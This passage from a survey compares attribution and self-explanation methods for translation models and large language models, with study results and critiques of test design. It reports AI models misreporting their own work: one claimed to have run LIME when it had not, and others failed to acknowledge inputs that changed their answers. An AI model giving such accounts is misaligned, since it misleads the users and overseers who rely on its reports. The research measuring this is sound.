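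Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained another Transformer to reconstruct each kind of map from the source and target texts. Its accuracy in recovering the three top-scoring source words for each target word correlated strongly with the student's gains (0.88 to 0.97 for human translations with Marian-MT maps). They conclude that the student benefits from maps it can imitate. This explains the ranking well but makes it weaker evidence of faithfulness, because attention maps are the easiest for a Transformer to imitate, having been produced by a Transformer through the same mechanism.

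Random maps and roughly diagonal ones lowered the score by two to four points, so the real maps contain useful information. A more informative control would be a map from a word-alignment program with no access to the teacher. If that map helped the student as much as attention did, the gains would have little to do with explaining the teacher.

### Why the rankings differ

Gradient times input does poorly in all four studies, though to different degrees. It is practically level with the gradient norm in the student test, but far behind it in the other tests that include both. Li and colleagues sum the products of gradient and embedding entries, so positive and negative products can cancel out, whereas Nourbakhsh and colleagues take the length of the vector of products, which avoids cancellation. Cancellation may therefore explain much of the poor performance, but this is only a guess because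 the studies differ in many other ways. Treviso and Martins tested no other gradient method, so the wide gap they found between attention and gradient times input isn't evidence against the gradient norm.

Attention does much better than the gradient norm in the student test and slightly better at picking the first aligned word, but worse in the test with two joined sentences and in Li and colleagues' test with new networks. This seems to be partly because the tests cover different words. The student test and the alignments cover only source words, where attention has a natural advantage because cross-attention has to find the source words to translate next. The other two tests also cover the translation so far. Last-layer attention included 2.41 stray target words per highlight but only 0.63 stray source words, so its weakness there is mostly on the target side.

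Li and colleagues compared the methods' choices of source words with human alignments. Attention had a clearly lower alignment error rate than gradient norm on the larger Chinese-English dataset (42.1% against 49.3%) and a slightly higher one on the other two datasets. In their test with new networks, gradient norm did better on all three, so the two evaluations disagree on the larger Chinese-English dataset.

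Deletion, greedy rationalization and value zeroing all run the model without certain words or their contributions, and each ranks first or nearly first in every study that includes it. No study compares the three with each other. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out most methods that alter the input, including LIME, because computing the maps for hundreds of thousands of sentences would have taken too long. So deletion or greedy rationalization is the better-supported choice for a single puzzling translation, while gradient norm is a reasonable substitute for explaining millions of words.

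### Translation by large language models

The models in these comparisons have a separate encoder for the source sentence. Large language models, which now do much of the best translation, usually read a single text that contains an instruction, perhaps some example translations, the source sentence and the translation so far, and an attribution method can highlight words in any of these parts. Recent work on such models has mostly used attribution to study translation and has done little to establish which method is best.

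*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) studied Llama-2, a general model from Meta, and Tower, a version of Llama-2 trained further for translation. The prompts contained five example translations. The study used ALTI, which estimates how much each token's vector after a layer depends on every token's vector before it. ALTI puts these estimates in a matrix for each layer and multiplies the matrices together to trace the output back to the input tokens.

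The source side of each example contributed more than its translation did, and earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In models not trained on parallel texts, the first example contributed most in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Some of the advantage of earlier examples may come from stacking layers in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. If three tokens pass through two such layers, each mixing the available tokens in equal parts, the third token's final vector is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third, even though neither layer favours early tokens. But position isn't the whole explanation, because when Zaranis and colleagues put an instruction before the examples, it contributed very little.

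In a further test, the last example was a copy of the test sentence with its correct translation, which any model should use. This greatly reduced Tower's bias toward the first example. In the models not trained on parallel data, the first example still contributed the most far more often than chance would predict.

Unusual attributions can reveal bad translations. In one case, the source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of the first example, and the output was an exact copy of that example's translation. Such a warning is useful even if the individual scores are imprecise.

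When a model translates a document, the relevant context may be in an earlier sentence, such as the noun that a pronoun refers to. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) measured how much such nouns contributed in five language models, using a variant of ALTI and deletion. By both methods, the nouns contributed least in EuroLLM and Tower, the two models that translated best. The agreement between two different methods makes this result more credible, although the differences between models were small and formed no clear pattern overall.

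Attention is harder to use in decoder-only language models because they have no cross-attention. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, needed a substitute for live speech translation, where a system has to avoid translating words that the speaker hasn't said yet. They compared Gemma 4's attention heads, each of which has its own set of weights, against word alignments produced by another language model. They chose the eight heads for which the source word each head weighted most matched the alignment most often. The system accepts a drafted word only if these heads point to a part of the source that is already available.

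For English to German with a delay of about two seconds, the system reached a BLEU score of 28.8, compared with 22.4 for the organisers' baseline, but the two systems differ in more than their use of attention. Even in the selected heads, only 17% of the attention fell on the source sentence, and 81% went to other parts of the prompt and the translation so far. Averaging all the heads, as the earlier studies did, would probably be a poor way to highlight input words for such a model.

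Heads chosen to match alignments produce plausible highlights by design, but the translation may not depend on them. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much translation depends on individual heads in Llama-2 by intervening on them and measuring how the score of the next word changed. Only a few heads changed it by more than 1%, mostly in the middle layers and the last two. Over 70% of these heads were the same for Chinese-to-English and English-to-Chinese translation. If the heads that track alignments were among these influential heads, there would be a better case for reading their attention as an explanation.

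## Large language models: requested highlights and models trained for attribution

Users of a large language model can get a highlight by asking for one. After the model has labelled a review as positive, they ask which words led to that label, and the model writes a list. This requires one extra answer but no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models available only through a chat window.

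### Nothing ties the answer to the words named

Unlike a selector, a request for a highlight doesn't restrict what the model reads. If the model answers first, the answer is already fixed when it lists the highlighted words. If it lists the words first, it can still use the whole text to answer.

For "superb and moving film", a model might answer "positive" because of "superb" alone and then list both adjectives. People who explain such a label usually mention both, and the model learned to write from texts by people. The list could also be correct, but one can't tell from how it was produced. (Running the model again on the listed words alone would turn the two calls into a select-then-predict model, with the exclusion guarantee and the hidden codes that come with it.)

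Asking the model how it chose the words doesn't help much either. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, prompted three models to describe how they had computed their importance scores. ChatGPT-5 most often described running LIME and supplied the formulas, though it had not run it. In several cases, it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently described a rule of thumb and stated in its output that it had not run the full LIME algorithm. Llama 3.1's descriptions varied between records of the same dataset.

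### Requested highlights against attribution scores

Brandl and Eberle (2024) report the most favourable result for requested highlights in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, which they have since revised to include newer models. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on three tasks: the sentiment of film-review sentences, signs of forced labour in news articles, and claims about the climate. Whenever a model answered correctly, they asked it for the words behind its answer.

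Agreement with human highlights varied widely by task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film reviews, 0.12 to 0.48 for forced labour and 0.12 to 0.24 for climate claims. Agreement among the climate annotators themselves was only 0.36, so the low scores there partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

To test faithfulness, they masked tokens step by step in the film reviews and news articles and tracked how far the correct answer's probability stayed ahead of the alternative's. This lead shrank fastest with the requested highlights, especially over the first 5–10% of tokens. Layer-wise relevance propagation came next, followed by gradient times input. Both attribution methods score the whole prompt, and they often gave the highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens every text. In the news articles,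 they gave high scores to datelines, bylines and names like "Reuters".

A high score for the opening marker may be faithful, since the model may not work properly without it. But every prompt contains that marker, so it can't explain why two articles got different labels. Anyone who wants a highlight of the article should rank only the article's tokens.

The comparison also favours the requested highlights because of how their tokens were ordered. A list of words has no order of importance, so Brandl and Eberle created one by finding which of the listed tokens lowered the correct answer's lead most when masked, and masking those first. This search optimises the quantity the test measures, and it was not applied to the attribution scores. When they masked the same tokens in random order, the effect was weaker and the sharp early drop disappeared. The comparison with human highlights is fairer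 because those were ordered by the same search, and the models' own highlights were at least as faithful overall.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model to pick as many words as people had marked, and used attention, gradient norm and gradient times input to select the same number. Then they masked the selected words and counted how often the predicted label changed.

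Before any fine-tuning, this test was close to meaningless on two of the three tasks. The models were often near random accuracy on sentence pairs and fact checking, and some gave almost every text the same label. Masking the entire input changed fewer than 2% of the labels for Mistral and Llama 2, so no highlight could have done well. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that such collapsed predictions explain why earlier studies found faithfulness to vary so much by model and task. They therefore fine-tuned the models on each task and repeated the test. Averaging their results over the three models gives these percentages of changed labels:

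| Words masked | Sentence pairs, after fine-tuning | Fact checking, after fine-tuning | Medical biographies, before | Medical biographies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested from the model | 23.9 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 13.0 |
| Attention | 34.9 | 10.6 | 23.9 | 12.4 |
| Gradient norm | 47.2 | 12.3 | 31.6 | 16.0 |
| Gradient × input | 44.4 | 12.3 | 31.6 | 17.5 |
| Random | 27.3 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Marked by people | 50.3 | 17.0 | 45.0 | 18.9 |

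After fine-tuning, the best attribution method beat the requested highlights for every model on every task. On sentence pairs, the requested words did worse than random ones for two of the three models. The requested words did poorly partly because the models didn't always follow instructions. They sometimes listed too few words or words that weren't in the text, while the random baseline always masked the full number.

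Fine-tuning may also have put the requested highlights at a disadvantage, since it trained the models to classify and not to explain. On sentence pairs, the overlap between Llama 3's requested highlights and people's highlights fell from 43 to 30 (F1, out of 100) after fine-tuning, while the overlap for gradient times input rose from 45 to 49. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 classified the medical biographies with 83% accuracy, and its requested highlights changed 36.9% of labels, compared with 28.8% for the best attribution method. The two older models showed no such advantage for requested highlights.

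Teofili and colleagues tested newer and larger models on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records, such as product listings from two shops, describe the same thing. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 for two kinds of explanation on ten datasets: a score for each attribute (a field such as the price) or token, and a counterfactual, which is an edited pair of records that would get the opposite answer.

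The researchers measured faithfulness by removing the top-scoring parts of the records and computing the area under the resulting F1 curve, where a smaller area indicates greater faithfulness. Attribute scores requested from the model gave areas between 0.15 and 0.32, while post-hoc methods designed for this task stayed below 0.1. The researchers also measured validity, the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer. At the attribute level, validity was 0.63 to 0.81 for requested counterfactuals and 0.82 to 1 for post-hoc ones.

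The gap in validity is less impressive than it looks, because the post-hoc methods edit the records and query the model until an edit changes the answer, while a model asked for a counterfactual gets one attempt. One post-hoc method, CERTA, had a validity of exactly 1 on every dataset, as expected from a method that checks its edits first. If two thirds or more of the model's single attempts work, it seems to have some information about its own behaviour, or at least about what usually makes two records match.

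The scores also depended on the prompt. Teofili and colleagues used three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for reasoning first, and one with worked examples. The rank correlation between the scores from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Llama and Claude, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. A user who rephrases the request may therefore get a noticeably different highlight for the same records.

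### Why the studies disagree

Text length is probably not the reason. In Brandl and Eberle's study, the methods differed most on the news articles, which average 945 tokens, and the requested highlights did well on them. In entity resolution, results for records of about 200 tokens were similar to results for much shorter ones. The requested explanations were markedly worse only on an artificial dataset with 210 attributes per pair.

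The task may matter more. The requested highlights did best on film reviews, news articles and biographies, where a few words in one text can determine the label. They did worst on sentence pairs and entity resolution, where the answer depends on how two texts compare. To explain a mismatch, a model has to name the words that differ, but naming the words that describe the topic may be easier. In one of Fayyaz and colleagues' examples, two sentences contradict each other because one mentions five children and the other ten, but Llama 3 listed "children" and "playing". All three studies fit this pattern, but they differ in so many other ways that attributing it to the task is only a guess.

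Brandl and Eberle considered only correct answers, which may also have favored the requested highlights. With two of the three prompts, Claude's requested scores were much more faithful when its answer was right, by about 0.47 on the area measure. The measure may exaggerate this difference, because removing decisive evidence from a wrongly classified pair can make the answer right and so raise F1. ChatGPT-5 and Llama showed almost no such difference.

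Test design probably explains most of the disagreement between the studies. Each test removes words and measures the change in output, so a method that has already tested such removals on the model has a large advantage. Brandl and Eberle gave the requested highlights this advantage by ordering the words by measured effect. Teofili and colleagues gave it to the post-hoc methods, which query the model on altered records. Only Fayyaz and colleagues gave it to neither side, and they found that attribution did better, by a wide margin on sentence pairs and a small one elsewhere. Theirs is the cleanest of the three comparisons, though the models they tested are small and now old.

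If the benefit comes from searching, the requested highlight is a sensible place to start. Teofili and colleagues' hybrid method, ELLMER, requests scores with all three prompts, keeps the parts that most often rank near the top, and runs a post-hoc method only on those. With CERTA, the area measure changed by only about 0.01 on average and validity stayed at 1. The hybrid cuts the computation needed for post-hoc explanation by up to a factor of ten. Brandl and Eberle's ordered highlights are in effect a hybrid of the same kind.

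Single words may also be too small a unit for such models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a simulation test in which GPT-5 mini predicted how three open models would answer a second question about a Wikipedia passage. It saw the model's answer to a first question, with or without an explanation. The table gives the range of the gain in exact matches over the three models, in percentage points:

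| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Most important token | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The tokens and sentences came from a method that alters the input and measures the effect. A highlighted sentence helped far more than a highlighted token, and more than an explanation the model wrote afterwards. Step-by-step reasoning helped most. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by 18.2 points on average for the other two models' answers, so most of the gain apparently came from information about the passage rather than about the particular model.

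### Training a model to accept masked text

In all the removal tests above, the model may never have seen texts with words missing. One remedy is to change the model so that its highlights can be tested properly. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, do this when fine-tuning RoBERTa. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. Hase and colleagues had trained on a fixed number of remaining words, and Vafa and colleagues had done something similar for translation, but a variable rate prepares the model for every stage of a removal test.

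When its input is fully masked, an ordinary fine-tuned model does worse than always guessing the most common class, but after masked fine-tuning it matches that baseline. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also compared the model's internal activations on texts with highlighted words masked and texts with random words masked. A statistical test found no sign that masking the highlighted words produced unusual inputs, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. They note that such a result doesn't prove there is no problem.

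This training makes the test fairer, because one can run recursive ROAR on the model itself without retraining at every step. It doesn't guarantee that any highlight is faithful, or even that a good one exists.

On film-review sentences, the gradient norm scored 40% and deletion 55% on the area score used for recursive ROAR. A version of deletion that separates words that support the label from words that oppose it scored 171%. It can exceed 100%, the score for an immediate drop to the level of a fully masked text, because it masks the supporting words first and leaves the opposing ones, which push the model towards the wrong label. Beam search, which looks directly for the most damaging masking order, scored 187%.

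Deletion and search have an advantage on this test because they use the same masking. The test isn't valid on models without masked fine-tuning, so there is no direct evidence that the fine-tuning makes any method more faithful.

Training for masking support didn't reduce accuracy on intact texts in the 16 classification datasets, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two datasets of artificial reasoning puzzles. Even that version has well under a billion parameters, and RoBERTa had already learned to fill in masked words before fine-tuning. Most large language models only learn to continue a text, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar leave masking support for those models to future work.

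### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues move the masking into pretraining and scale up to 8 billion parameters with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns to generate text by filling in masked tokens. Each block of a training text gets its own random masking rate, so mask tokens appear in every position and in all kinds of contexts.

They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions for a specified set of changes to the input. Validity requires that the model was trained on inputs changed in this way. Agreement requires that the attribution predicts what each change does to the output score, within a tolerance ξ:

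|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Training on masked text supplies validity. Agreement is a separate matter, as the toy review shows. Suppose that masking an adjective simply sets its switch to 0 and that the toy model has seen plenty of masked reviews. Masking either adjective leaves the score at 1.5, and masking both lowers it by 3. An attribution predicts the effect of masking both by adding up their scores:

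| Scores for "superb" and "moving" | Error when either one is masked | Error when both are masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (deletion) | 0 | 3 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 (integrated gradients, Shapley values) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

No pair of scores has a maximum error below 1. To predict both single removals within ξ, each score must be at most ξ, so their sum is at most 2ξ. The sum must also be within ξ of 3, which requires ξ to be at least 1. One number per word therefore can't describe an "or" exactly, however well the model handles masked text. The definition is useful because it makes people state which removals the scores should predict and how closely.

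Steerling computes its input highlights using integrated gradients with the mask embedding as the baseline, which largely solves the problem of how to represent an absent word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues say the model was trained on the path from the mask to the real word, but this seems too strong. The model was trained on both masks and words, but the points between them are blends of the two embeddings, which don't occur in ordinary masked text.

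A model trained with masks also learns to guess the masked word. Masking "Angeles" after "Los" may hardly change the output, because the model can fill in the missing word. The score then measures what the word adds to what the context already reveals. That is a sensible thing to measure, but a reader might take a low score to mean that the model did not use the word.

Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The difference in computation makes it hard to say how much of the gap comes from interpretability. In experiments at smaller scales, adding a layer of human-readable concepts to the model caused only a small, fixed penalty, but these experiments did not measure the effect of training on masked text.

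### Training a model to name what changed its answer

Another approach is to still ask the model for its reasons, but train it to report them correctly. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, start with a question such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. They insert a word, such as "secretly" before "stayed late", and check whether the model's answer changes. The model then explains its answer to the modified question. It gets a reward of 1 if it mentions the inserted word when the answer changed, or leaves it out when the answer didn't change, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions change the answer, so always mentioning the word gets the same average reward as never mentioning it.

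Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. On new questions with inserted words, the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. With inserted hints, such as a teacher's opinion about the right answer, the correlation was as high as 0.66. For the untrained models, it was near zero. The researchers also trained models only to say yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. These models learned this task about as well, but still didn't mention the words in their explanations.

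The gains are hard to interpret because the labels for what changed the answer came from the model before training. If training also changed how the model answers, some labels became outdated, and part of the improvement may come from answers drifting towards the old labels. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure this drift or any change in accuracy on the tasks. Most of the skill was also specific to the kind of insertion used in training. Llama trained on single words reached only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

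Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, study whole pieces of information supplied with a question, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. They first tested eleven frontier models without special training. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine models acknowledged it in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that made no difference.

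Their training method, CREDIT, takes its labels from the model's own behaviour:

1. The model answers a question with the extra information present and ends with a line naming what it relied on.
2. The same model answers four more times without that information.
3. The information counts as influential if the model gave the answer it points to, but gave that answer at most once in the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if that answer came up at least three times anyway, or if the model didn't follow the information in the first place. Two out of four is too close to call, and the example is dropped.
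4. A program rewrites the last line to match the label, and the model trains on the corrected response.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: influential pieces that the model names and non-influential ones that it leaves out. Naming everything, naming nothing and guessing all score 0.50. The results for users' suggestions on test questions were:

| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers that match the suggestion, before | Answers that match the suggestion, after |
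|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The last two columns are the most informative, because a trivial rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on all answers. It scores this well because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggestion on their own. Among matching answers, the rule is no better than chance, while CREDIT does clearly better. Shuffling the training labels brought Qwen3-8B back to 0.50, so the improvement comes from the labels and not from practice in writing the last line.

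Training seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Qwen3-8B's accuracy went from 59% to 57% with a wrong suggestion and from 87% to 86% with a correct one. The other models showed no clear drop either. All the trained models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Training does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Across six types of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was wrong in about one case in six. Performance also depends on what the training covered. Training on suggestions alone lowered the model's balanced accuracy for the output of software tools from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either a suggestion or nothing. Training on four types of information helped with some new types, such as claims of expertise (0.68 to 0.79), but barely helped with notes in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message (0.62 to 0.63).

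Rerunning the model without each piece remains the more reliable check, though it takes more runs as the number of pieces grows. But like deleting one word at a time, it can miss redundant evidence. If a user's suggestion and a retrieved passage both point to the same wrong answer, the labelling rule would probably count neither as influential. Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested prompts with several pieces of information, but only where the pieces pointed to different answers.
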